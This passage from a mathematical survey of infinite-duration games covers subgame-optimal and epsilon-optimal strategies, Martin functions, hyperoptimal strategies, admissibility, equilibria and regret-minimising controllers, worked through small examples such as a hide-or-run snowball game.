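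The value is 1 while Max hides. If we enter this 1 in the table for "another round", every entry is 1 except the one for running into a throw, which is 0. Hiding therefore keeps the value, and running with any positive probability lowers it. But a player who always hides may never get home. The same conflict arose in the bounded version of 𝒜, where leaving lowered the value and never leaving gave a payoff of 0. In a deterministic reachability game, Max can always avoid this conflict, because some move towards the target keeps the value.

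Min doesn't have this difficulty in reachability games, because Min's payoff cannot drop suddenly at a limit. A strategy that keeps the value is therefore optimal for Min. The 2024 paper on memoryless strategies shows that if Max has an optimal strategy from some vertices, a single memoryless strategy, usually randomised, is optimal from all of them.

### Staying within ε after every history

Running with probability ε is within ε of optimal after every history, not only at the start. Several theorems show that such strategies exist for much more general payoffs, under somewhat different assumptions:

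- Mashiah-Yaakovi (2015), in *Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games with Borel Measurable Payoffs*, considers stochastic games with bounded Borel payoffs. Her proof contains the result, although her paper does not state it separately.
- Flesch and colleagues consider two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions and countably many vertices. They allow bounded universally measurable payoffs, a larger class than the Borel payoffs.
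- *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* covers any finite number of players, with finitely many actions, at most countably many vertices and bounded Borel payoffs. Each player can come within ε of the best expected payoff that can be guaranteed against all the others.
- Gimbert and Kelmendi prove the result for finite turn-based games with chance and bounded, measurable, prefix-independent payoffs.

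Gimbert and Kelmendi build their strategy from a nearly optimal one whose moves never lower the value. Max follows the latter and, whenever the rest of it guarantees too little, forgets the past and starts it again. They show that Max restarts only finitely often with probability 1. The play after the last restart determines the payoff, because the payoff does not depend on the beginning of the play.

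The paper on general payoff functions uses a different method, which goes back to Martin's proof and its extension by Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth. The idea is to play a small table game after every history, using numbers slightly below the true values. For every ε > 0 there is a function D, called a Martin function, with these properties:

- D(h) lies between aVal(h) − ε and aVal(h).
- If we write D instead of the true values in the table after h, the value of the table is at least D(h).
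- A strategy that plays optimally in each of these tables guarantees at least the value of the current table in the whole game.

In the hide-or-run game with ε = 0.1, let D be 0.9 while Max hides, 1 at home and 0 after a hit. "Another round" is now worth 0.9 instead of 1, so Max loses value by hiding when Min waits. Max's optimal mixed action is to run with probability 1/11. The expected value in the table is then (10/11) · 0.9 + 1/11 = 10/11 if Min waits, and also 10/11 if Min throws. Running with probability 1/11 in every round does guarantee 10/11 in the whole game.

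So with a Martin function, Max only has to think one round ahead, whereas preserving the true value was not enough. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) builds strategies for prefix-independent payoffs in the same way. The theorem on Martin functions requires ε > 0, and the general existence result fails for ε = 0 even in two-player zero-sum mean-payoff games.

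Max can even make the error shrink during the game. Suppose Max runs with probability 1/(n + 1) in round n. From round n on, the snowball hits Max with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and if Min always waits, the probability that Max is still hiding after round m is n/(m + 1), which tends to 0 as m grows. Max therefore guarantees 1 − 1/(n + 1) from round n on. The error tends to 0 along the only infinite play in which Max keeps hiding, but the strategy is still not optimal.

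In the games without chance from the section on continuity, a strategy whose errors shrank fast enough had to be exactly optimal. That argument used the smallest loss Max could incur with one move. Here there is no smallest loss, because Max can run with an arbitrarily small probability. Even so, the error cannot shrink arbitrarily fast. If Max must stay within 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the value from each round n on, Max can run in round n with probability at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, since Min might throw. If Min instead always waits, the probability that Max ever runs is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, which is too small to meet the required guarantee of at least 3/4 in round 1.

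Flesch and colleagues show that every game in their class has such a critical rate, which sets a positive tolerance for each history. If Max has a strategy that stays within all these tolerances, Max also has a subgame-optimal strategy, possibly a different one.

### When exact optimality is possible

Bordais and colleagues characterise the subgame-optimal strategies in finite games with simultaneous and random moves and a prefix-independent win/lose condition. The value then depends only on the current vertex. A strategy σ of Max is subgame-optimal exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

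1. σ is locally optimal, which means that its mixed action after every history is optimal in the table of next values.
2. After every history and against every deterministic strategy of Min, Max wins with probability 1 if the play settles among vertices of one positive value. More precisely, for each positive number u, the plays that settle among vertices of value u but are lost have total probability 0.

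When a play stays among vertices of value 1/2, Max must win almost surely. The deterministic test requires every play to pay at least the limit of the values along it, and with chance moves this must hold with probability 1. If the limit is 1/2 and the only payoffs are 0 and 1, the payoff has to be 1. A value of 1/2 therefore reflects the chance that the play will leave for vertices with other values, such as 0 and 1.

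To see that condition 2 is necessary, suppose that after some history Max loses with positive probability while the play stays among vertices of value u > 0. By Paul Lévy's zero-one law, the probability of winning, recalculated as the play unfolds, tends to 0 on almost every lost play. It therefore falls below u at some point, and σ is not optimal there. Conversely, if σ is locally optimal, then with probability 1 the play settles among vertices of a single value, and the expectation of that value is at least the starting value. If Max wins almost surely whenever the play settles on a positive value, Max's probability of winning is at least the starting value.

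We can make hide-or-run prefix-independent by letting Max win if the token is at home infinitely often, since the token never leaves home. Max's only locally optimal strategy is to always hide. If Min always waits, the play stays at a vertex of value 1 and Max loses, so condition 2 fails.

### Optimal from every vertex, but not after every history

With a prefix-independent payoff and no chance, optimal strategies from every vertex can be combined into a subgame-optimal one. This fails when moves are simultaneous. The following game is a variant of one that Bordais and colleagues use. At a vertex q, Max picks a, b or c while Min picks 1, 2 or 3. Max wins if the token visits a vertex x only finitely often and does not end in a losing vertex. From x, the token always returns to q.

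| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | stay at q | go to x | fair coin toss decides |
| b | go to x | Max wins | fair coin toss decides |
| c | Max wins | Max wins | Max loses |

Min can hold Max to 1/2 by always picking 3. Max can guarantee exactly 1/2 by playing b in round n with probability 1/2ⁿ and a with the remaining probability.

- If Min picks 1 forever, the expected number of b's is at most 1. The token visits x only finitely often with probability 1, and Max wins.
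- If Min picks 3, Max wins with probability 1/2.
- If Min picks 2 in round n, Max wins at once with probability e. Otherwise the token returns to q through x, and from then on Max plays c with probability e and a otherwise. This guarantees (1 − e)/2, because Max eventually wins with c if Min never picks 3. Altogether Max wins with probability at least e + (1 − e)²/2 = 1/2 + e²/2.

This strategy is optimal but not subgame-optimal. After Min has picked 2, it guarantees only (1 − e)/2 at a vertex of value 1/2. This loss does not lower what the strategy guarantees from the start, because Min's choice of 2 gave Max a chance to win immediately.

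No other strategy is subgame-optimal either. Local optimality rules out c, since c loses against 3. If Min picks 1 forever, the token must visit x only finitely often for Max to win, so the probability of b must tend to 0. Min can therefore pick 1 until this probability is below 1/8, pick 2 once, pick 1 again until it is below 1/16, pick 2 once, and so on. Max wins immediately with total probability at most 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. Otherwise the token visits x infinitely often and Max loses.

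The switching construction fails here because a mistake by Min need not raise the value. When Min picks 2 while b is possible, Max gains only if b comes up. If it doesn't, the token returns to q, where the value is still 1/2, and Min can repeat the mistake infinitely often while keeping the total loss arbitrarily small.

The optimal strategy uses infinitely many mixed actions, and this is unavoidable. Bordais and colleagues prove that if some optimal strategy uses only finitely many, as every finite-memory strategy does, then some subgame-optimal strategy does too. Subgame-optimal strategies can be simpler than optimal ones. If the token must visit a target infinitely often, or only finitely often, there is a positional subgame-optimal strategy whenever there is any subgame-optimal strategy. Parity conditions can require infinite memory even when Max can win almost surely after every history,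 but if some optimal strategy uses finitely many mixed actions, some positional strategy is also optimal.

A game has a subgame-optimal strategy exactly when some locally optimal strategy gives Max a positive probability of winning from every vertex of positive value. To construct a subgame-optimal strategy, Bordais and colleagues group the vertices by value. For each positive value, they define a restricted game in which Max can use only locally optimal mixed actions, and they treat leaving the group as a move into a game Max can win. Every vertex in this restricted game has a positive value, and they prove that Max then has a strategy that wins almost surely after every history. Combining the strategies for all the groups gives a subgame-optimal one.

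### Doing strictly better than the value

Max cannot guarantee 1 in the hide-or-run game, but Min might still be unable to prevent Max from winning with probability 1. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) studies strategies that do prevent this. It calls a strategy hyperoptimal if it secures strictly better than the value against every opponent, even if the opponent can get arbitrarily close to the value. For Min, this means the expected payoff is always strictly below the value.

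Min has such a strategy in hide-or-run. Before the game, Min secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, Min never throws. On tails, Min throws with probability 1/2 in every round. If Max never runs, then with probability 1/2 Min never throws and Max stays behind the bush forever. If Max hides for n rounds and then runs, the snowball hits Max with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺², which is greater than 0. Every randomised strategy of Max is a mixture of these, so no strategy of Max wins with probability 1.

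Min has to keep the coin secret, because Max would run if Max knew that it had shown heads. Without the coin, Min can get the same effect by throwing with a probability that shrinks from round to round, but this requires infinite memory. Against a finite-memory strategy without a secret coin, Max faces a finite decision problem that has an optimal solution, so Max reaches the value.

In the deterministic games with Borel payoffs from the section on determinacy, Max has no optimal strategy exactly when Min can keep every play strictly below the value. With simultaneous moves, Max still has no optimal strategy if Min has a hyperoptimal one, since playing the two against each other would give a contradiction. But Max can now lack an optimal strategy even when Min has no hyperoptimal one.

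Asadi and colleagues show this by making the snowball explosive, so that Max now gets 1/2 for hiding from a throw. Max still gets 1 for running while Min waits and 0 for being hit or hiding forever. Min can hold Max to 1/2 by throwing with probability 1/2 in every round. Max can guarantee (1 − ε)/2 by running with probability ε in every round, so the value is 1/2. Max cannot guarantee exactly 1/2, because Min can again wait until the first round in which Max runs with positive probability p and then throw. This gives Max an expected payoff of (1 − p)/2.

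Min has no hyperoptimal strategy in this game. Let pₙ be the probability that Min throws in round n if the game is still going. If pₙ is greater than 1/2 in every round, Max always hides, Min eventually throws with probability 1, and Max gets 1/2. If pₙ is at most 1/2 in some round n, Max hides until that round and then runs. Max gets 1/2 if Min has thrown earlier, and otherwise an expected payoff of 1 − pₙ, which is at least 1/2. Max can therefore get at least 1/2 against any given strategy of Min, although no single strategy of Max achieves this against all of them.

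The deterministic proof doesn't carry over to expected payoffs (see the section on determinacy). Without chance, at least one player has an optimal strategy, but a single random move can leave both players without one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the players enter the bounded version of 𝒜, where Max has no optimal strategy, or its mirror image, where Min has none. The value is 1/2. Max can guarantee any expected payoff below 1/2 and Min can enforce any upper bound above it, but neither can secure 1/2 itself.

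For games with a single undecided vertex, Asadi and colleagues give an exact criterion. They call an action of Max critical if it keeps the value against all of Min's optimal memoryless strategies. If the value is positive and endless play pays 0, Min has a hyperoptimal strategy exactly when some optimal memoryless strategy of Min prevents the game from ending as long as Max uses only critical actions. Hiding is the only critical action in both snowball games. In the original game, every strategy of Min is optimal, including never throwing, which keeps the game going while Max hides. With the explosive snowball, Min must throw with probability at least 1/2 in each round to hold Max to the value, so the game ends even if Max always hides.

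More generally, if Min has a hyperoptimal strategy, Min can obtain one by secretly choosing between two memoryless optimal strategies with a separate coin for each vertex. This holds in games with one undecided vertex, and in games on larger graphs where every final payoff to Max is at least 0 and endless play pays 0. An algorithm can therefore search for such pairs to decide whether Min can keep the expected payoff strictly below a given rational number. This takes polynomial time with one undecided vertex and polynomial space on these larger graphs.

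## What follows for other problems once such strategies exist?

In games without chance, worst-case optimal strategies after every history help to prove that a player has a strategy no other strategy dominates, to construct equilibria among several players, and to build controllers that profit from an opponent's mistakes. Some of these results need a single strategy that is optimal after every history, while others allow a different optimal strategy for each history.

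### Dominance and cooperation

When several players each have their own payoff, a player's opponents do not necessarily want to lower that player's payoff. We call the player under study Max and treat all the others together as Min, whose moves Max cannot predict. A strategy σ′ of Max dominates σ if it gives Max at least as high a payoff as σ against every strategy of Min and a higher one against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no strategy dominates it. This definition uses only Max's payoff, so Max does not need to know what the other players want.

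A subgame-optimal strategy need not be admissible. Suppose that in a mean-payoff game, Max can choose a loop of weight 1 or move to a vertex where Min chooses between loops of weight 1 and 2. Both choices guarantee the value, 1, but the second dominates the first because Min might choose the loop of weight 2.

To describe what Max can hope for, we replace the infimum in the definition of the guarantee by a supremum:

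cVal(h, σ) = sup over all strategies τ of Min of payoff(Out(h, σ, τ)),

cVal(h) = sup over all strategies σ of Max of cVal(h, σ).

The cooperative value cVal(h) is the best payoff that Max and Min could reach together after h. Unlike aVal, it never rises along a play, because every play still possible later was already possible earlier.

Brenguier and colleagues call a game well-formed if, after every history, each player has a strategy that attains aVal and a strategy that attains cVal. The two strategies may differ, and both may change from one history to the next. Brenguier and colleagues prove by construction that every player in a well-formed game has an admissible strategy.

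- If cVal(h) > aVal(h), Max picks a play that continues h and pays cVal(h), and follows it as long as Min does. If Min leaves this play, Max picks a new one in the same way.
- Once the token reaches a history h with cVal(h) = aVal(h), Max switches to a strategy that is worst-case optimal at h and keeps it forever.

This strategy σ is admissible. Suppose σ′ dominates it, and let h be a history at which the two first choose different moves. If cVal(h) > aVal(h), Min can cooperate after the move of σ and oppose Max after the move of σ′. Then σ gets cVal(h), while σ′ gets at most slightly more than aVal(h), so σ′ does not dominate σ. If the two values are equal, σ always gets cVal(h) after h, and no strategy can get more.

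Max can switch plans infinitely often here without harm, although doing so ruined the strategy in the gift game. The first rule only requires that the best payoff remain achievable at each history, and the current plan always ensures this. The construction uses a worst-case optimal strategy only where cooperation cannot improve the payoff, and then follows that same strategy for the rest of the play.

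If either half of well-formedness fails, Max may have no admissible strategy. In the game 𝒜 of the section on determinacy, no strategy attains aVal, and visiting a once more before leaving improves any strategy that leaves. In its variant 𝒢, where Min may block the way to a, only cVal is unattained, but Max still has no admissible strategy. A strategy that never leaves always gets 0, so trying to reach a once and then leaving dominates it. If a strategy leaves after some history, trying once more before leaving dominates it, because Min may let the token through and the attempt cannot lower Max's payoff.

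### Which strategies are admissible?

A third value describes how much Max can hope for without taking risks. Let acVal(h) be the supremum of cVal(h, σ) over all strategies σ that are worst-case optimal at h. Brenguier and colleagues prove that σ is admissible if and only if one of the following holds at every history h that is compatible with σ and ends at a vertex of Max:

1. cVal(h, σ) > aVal(h), so with Min's help σ can get more than any strategy could guarantee at h.
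2. aVal(h, σ) = cVal(h, σ) = aVal(h) = acVal(h), so σ gets exactly the value, and no worst-case optimal strategy could get more.

The condition has to hold at all these histories because an early choice can commit Max to a later one. In a simplified form of one of their examples, Max can take a payoff of 5 at once or move on to a vertex with two options, a sure 3 and a gamble in which Min picks 9 or 2. If the game starts at the second vertex, both options are admissible. If it starts at the first, moving on and then taking the 3 is not admissible, since Max could have had 5. Moving on and gambling is still admissible, because it could yield 9.

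This theorem requires worst-case optimal strategies after every history, but not strategies that attain the cooperative value. The proof uses the assumption in both directions.

Suppose first that σ violates both conditions at h. There are two cases. If σ guarantees less than aVal(h) and never gets more than aVal(h), Max dominates σ by switching at h to a strategy that is worst-case optimal there, which exists by assumption. If σ always gets exactly aVal(h) but acVal(h) is larger, some other worst-case optimal strategy can get more, and switching to it at h dominates σ.

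Conversely, suppose σ satisfies one of the conditions at each of its histories, but σ′ dominates it. Take a play on which σ′ does better, and let h be the history where the two strategies first differ. Under condition 1, Min can again cooperate with σ and oppose σ′, so σ′ does not dominate σ. Under condition 2, σ gets exactly aVal(h), so σ′ can never let the value fall below aVal(h), since Min could then hold it to less. Max could therefore follow the better play and, if Min leaves it, switch to a strategy that is worst-case optimal from there. This combined strategy guarantees aVal(h) and can get more, which contradicts acVal(h) = aVal(h). Each play uses at most one of these fallback strategies, so each only needs to be worst-case optimal from the history where Max switches to it.

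The characterisation fails without the assumption. One counterexample is the bounded version of 𝒜 with an added edge from s₁ to a vertex where Min picks a payoff of 1 or 0. The value at s₁ is 1, but no strategy attains it. Going to Min's vertex at once is admissible, because if Min picks 1 only when the token arrives immediately, every other strategy gets less than 1. But this strategy satisfies neither condition, since its best possible payoff is 1 and it guarantees only 0. The example also shows that admissible strategies can exist in games that are not well-formed.

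The characterisation gives an algorithm for checking whether a finite-memory strategy is admissible. For a prefix-independent payoff, the three values depend only on the current vertex, so the algorithm computes them and checks the conditions at each reachable pair of a vertex and a memory state. Brenguier and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for Inf, Sup, LimInf and LimSup, and that the problem is in NP and coNP for the mean payoff. Computing aVal was the only step there not known to take polynomial time, and Lu, Xiao and Fang published a polynomial-time algorithm for it in November 2026.

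### When waiting for help costs nothing

Even in a well-formed game, admissibility and worst-case optimality can be incompatible. Consider a mean-payoff game modelled on one by Brenguier and colleagues. From a vertex s, Max can move to a loop of weight 1 or to a vertex owned by Min. From there, Min can return to s or move to a loop of weight 2. All other edges have weight 0.

The value at s is 1 and the cooperative value is 2. Let σₖ be the strategy that moves to Min's vertex up to k times and then leaves. Each σₖ guarantees 1, but σₖ₊₁ dominates it, because the extra visit may yield 2 and otherwise changes nothing. The only admissible strategy never leaves, and it gets 0 if Min always sends the token back. So no admissible strategy is optimal from the start or dominates any σₖ.

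Dietmar Berwanger showed in 2007 that in win/lose games, every strategy that is not admissible is dominated by an admissible one. This property fails for numerical payoffs, so *Beyond admissibility* (2018) studies increasing chains of strategies, such as σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, …, instead of single strategies.

Brenguier and colleagues call a strategy σ worst-case cooperative optimal if, at every history h compatible with it, σ guarantees aVal(h) and also keeps the best cooperation open, so that cVal(h, σ) = acVal(h). They show that such strategies are always admissible, but note that some well-formed games have none. The game above is an example, because acVal is 2 at every visit to s, so Max would have to keep the chance of 2 open forever and yet eventually leave s.

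The conflict disappears when waiting lowers the payoff, as it does in discounted-sum games. In *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret*, Cadilhac, Pérez and van den Bogaard (2018) show that Max then has a positional strategy that is worst-case optimal after every history and, among such strategies, allows the highest payoff if the opponent cooperates. They use this to prove that for every strategy σ some admissible strategy does at least as well as σ against every opponent. Max follows σ until it violates both conditions of the characterisation, and then switches to the positional strategy.

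*Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which a robot must reach a goal at the lowest total cost, with no assumption about what the environment wants. Each of the robot's actions has a positive cost, and never reaching the goal costs ∞. Worst-case cooperative optimal strategies always exist in these games, and at least one is memoryless, so admissible strategies always exist too.

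Some admissible strategies are not memoryless, however. At each step, an admissible strategy must either play it safe or keep open a total cost below the lowest one the robot could have guaranteed at any point so far. So the same choice can be admissible after one history but not after another that ends at the same vertex. For example, the sure 3 was admissible from the second vertex but not after Max had passed up the 5. An algorithm that lists all admissible strategies within a cost budget therefore unrolls the game into a tree of histories, and it runs in polynomial time if the budget is fixed.

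Admissible strategies can also take needless risks. In one example of Muvvala and colleagues, the robot can guarantee reaching the goal at cost 10, but an admissible strategy can instead take a route that costs 1 if the environment helps and may never reach the goal if it doesn't. They therefore define admissible winning strategies, which never give up a guarantee of reaching the goal once the robot has one, and prove that these always exist. If the robot has no such guarantee, an admissible strategy still has it try to reach the goal. In their experiment, a robot arm builds an arch while a person can undo its moves, so no strategy guarantees success. The arm keeps building, and a worst-case cooperative optimal strategy puts a box on top because moving a cylinder instead would cost two units rather than one.

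### From optimal strategies to equilibria

If a zero-sum game is determined after every history, any pair of subgame-optimal strategies, one for each player, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let σ and τ be such strategies for Max and Min. After any history h, σ guarantees a payoff of at least aVal(h) and τ allows at most aVal(h), so the payoff is exactly aVal(h) and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

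Determinacy is essential here. In the undetermined game built with the axiom of choice, every strategy is optimal from the start, but there is no equilibrium, because whoever loses can always switch to a strategy that beats the opponent's.

In games with several players, each with a different payoff, worst-case optimal strategies can be used to punish deviations. Let every player follow a strategy that is consistent-optimal against all the others, and let ρ be the resulting play. If a player leaves ρ, the others jointly limit that player's payoff to the value after the deviation. By the one-step rule, a player's own move cannot raise this value, and ρ gives each player at least their value at each of its histories. So no player gains by deviating, and the strategies, together with these punishments, form a Nash equilibrium. The strategies must be optimal after every history, not just from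 the start, because other players' moves can raise a player's value along ρ, and a player who failed to exploit the rise would want to deviate.

Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan trace this construction to Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman, who used ε-optimal strategies to prove that every game with bounded Borel payoffs has an ε-equilibrium. Le Roux and Pauly prove a version with finite memory. Besides determinacy after every history, they make the assumptions behind the finite-memory switching strategy, with k strategies of T bits each and deciding automata of D bits. With p players, the game then has a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses

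p(kD + kT + log k) + 1 bits.

The expression in brackets is the memory of one switching strategy. Every player runs the switching strategies of all p players to detect a deviation and identify who deviated. The last bit records whether a deviation has happened. After one, the players no longer need this memory for detection, so they can use it for the punishment. The punishers need only one strategy that is optimal right after the deviation, so they never have to switch again. For three players with k = 4, T = 2 and D = 3, the bound is 3 · 22 + 1 = 67 bits.

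The players may have different kinds of goals, because each assumption concerns one player at a time. Le Roux and Pauly also use the rounding from the section on memory to show that finite-memory ε-equilibria exist in games where each player combines a mean payoff with a parity condition.

### When the punishers must not hurt themselves

Punishing another player may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so the threat may not be credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that aren't credible, but is harder to obtain. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan prove that if all payoffs are bounded and lower semicontinuous, there is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Rounding the payoffs first leaves only finitely many payoff values, and subgame-optimal strategies exist in that case.

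Let α(h) be the value that the player about to move after history h can guarantee against the other. Call a play acceptable from h onwards if, at every later history, it gives the player about to move a payoff of at least α at that history. Acceptable plays exist because one results when each player follows a subgame-optimal strategy for the zero-sum game with that player's own payoff. Each player needs a single strategy that is optimal after every history, since the play has to meet the bounds at all of its histories.

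The proof then raises the bounds. If only acceptable plays can follow a move, the player at h can count on at least the payoff of the worst acceptable play after the best move, which may exceed α(h). Higher bounds make fewer plays acceptable, which may raise the bounds again. This can take transfinitely many steps, but the bounds eventually stop changing, and Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan show that some acceptable plays always remain.

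The players follow an acceptable play. If one of them deviates, both switch to the acceptable play from that point that is worst for the deviator. This threat is credible because the play is acceptable for the punisher too. A player who deviates finitely often gains nothing. A player who deviates forever produces a play that is the limit of the plays the punisher started to follow. None of those plays gives the deviator a higher payoff than the original, so by lower semicontinuity the limit doesn't either.

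Requiring both payoffs to be lower semicontinuous is very restrictive in a zero-sum game. One player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so both must then be continuous, and the section on continuity already covers that case. The theorem is useful mainly when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

Subgame-optimal strategies in the underlying zero-sum games do not guarantee that a multiplayer game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In zero-sum mean-payoff games both players have positional subgame-optimal strategies, but Brice points out that mean-payoff games with several players need not have such an equilibrium. He proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is one that gives each player a payoff in a prescribed range.

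### Controllers that exploit mistakes

Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, construct subgame-optimal controllers for specifications in robust linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences with statements such as "p always holds". The robust version, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced, replaces true and false by five truth values. For "p always holds" they mean the following:

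| Truth value | How often p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | always |
| 0111 | from some point on, but not always |
| 0011 | infinitely often, but not from some point on |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never |

An implication gets the value 1111 if its conclusion has at least the value of its premise, and otherwise gets the value of the conclusion. If the premise is an assumption about the environment and the conclusion is the controller's goal, a small violation of the assumption therefore excuses only a small failure to meet the goal.

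We can treat the five truth values as payoffs. The usual approach finds the largest value that the controller can guarantee from the start and a strategy that guarantees it. Suppose the specification is "the room is always warm" and the environment can open a window whenever it likes. If the controller can warm the room again each time, it guarantees 0011. If the window later jams shut, the controller could keep the room warm from then on and reach 0111, but a strategy that is optimal only from the start may still heat the room only now and then.

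Nayak and colleagues call a strategy adaptive if it secures the best possible truth value after every history, which is subgame-optimality for this payoff. The payoff takes only five values, so the switching construction applies, and the controller changes strategy at most four times once it has taken over. Their version runs parity automata alongside the play to detect the environment's bad moves. Computing the strategy takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as does ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic, so adaptivity adds essentially nothing to the worst-case running time.

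A strongly adaptive strategy is worst-case optimal after every history and also gives the environment as many opportunities as possible to make bad moves. Such a strategy does not always exist, but an algorithm can decide in doubly exponential time whether one does. The game with the loops of weight 1 and 2 shows how one can fail to exist. Another visit to Min's vertex always gives Min another chance to err, but a controller that never leaves guarantees nothing.

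### Optimism with a deadline

A controller may also be willing to risk part of its guarantee for a chance at something better. Cadilhac and colleagues measure the cost of such decisions by regret. The regret of σ is the largest amount by which Max, knowing Min's strategy in advance, could have improved on σ:

Reg(σ) = sup over τ of ( sup over σ′ of payoff(Out(v₀, σ′, τ)) − payoff(Out(v₀, σ, τ)) ).

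Let Reg be the smallest regret that any strategy achieves. For the discounted sum, the following strategy has regret Reg and is also admissible. Max starts with a positional strategy that aims for the cooperative value, and switches for good to a worst-case cooperative optimal one on reaching a vertex v after i moves with

λⁱ(cVal(v) − aVal(v)) ≤ Reg.

The left-hand side is the most that Max can still gain by relying on the opponent to cooperate. It shrinks as i grows, so doing so eventually stops being worthwhile.

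For example, let λ = 1/2, and let Max own a vertex v. From v, Max can take an edge of weight 1, followed by 0s forever, or an edge of weight 0 to a vertex owned by Min. From there, Min can return the token to v by an edge of weight 0 or take an edge of weight 4, followed by 4s forever. The value of v is 1. Its cooperative value is 4, since the 4s are worth 8 at Min's vertex and half as much at v. Each time Max moves to Min's vertex and Min returns the token, two moves pass and all later payoffs are divided by 4.

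| Attempts before leaving | Guarantee | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| never leave | 0 | 1 |

If Max leaves at once, the regret is 4 − 1 = 3, because Min might have granted the prize. If Max tries once, fails and then leaves, the payoff is 1/4 instead of the 1 from leaving at the start, so the regret is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. More attempts lower the guarantee further, so the smallest regret is 3/4. The formula gives the same deadline, since 3/2ⁱ is at most 3/4 from i = 2 on, which is right after the first failed attempt.

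Leaving at once is the only subgame-optimal strategy and is admissible, but it has the largest regret in the table. The regret-minimising strategy gives up three quarters of the guarantee and relies on the subgame-optimal strategy to keep the loss from growing. Cadilhac and colleagues show that polynomial space is enough to compute the smallest possible regret of a discounted-sum game.
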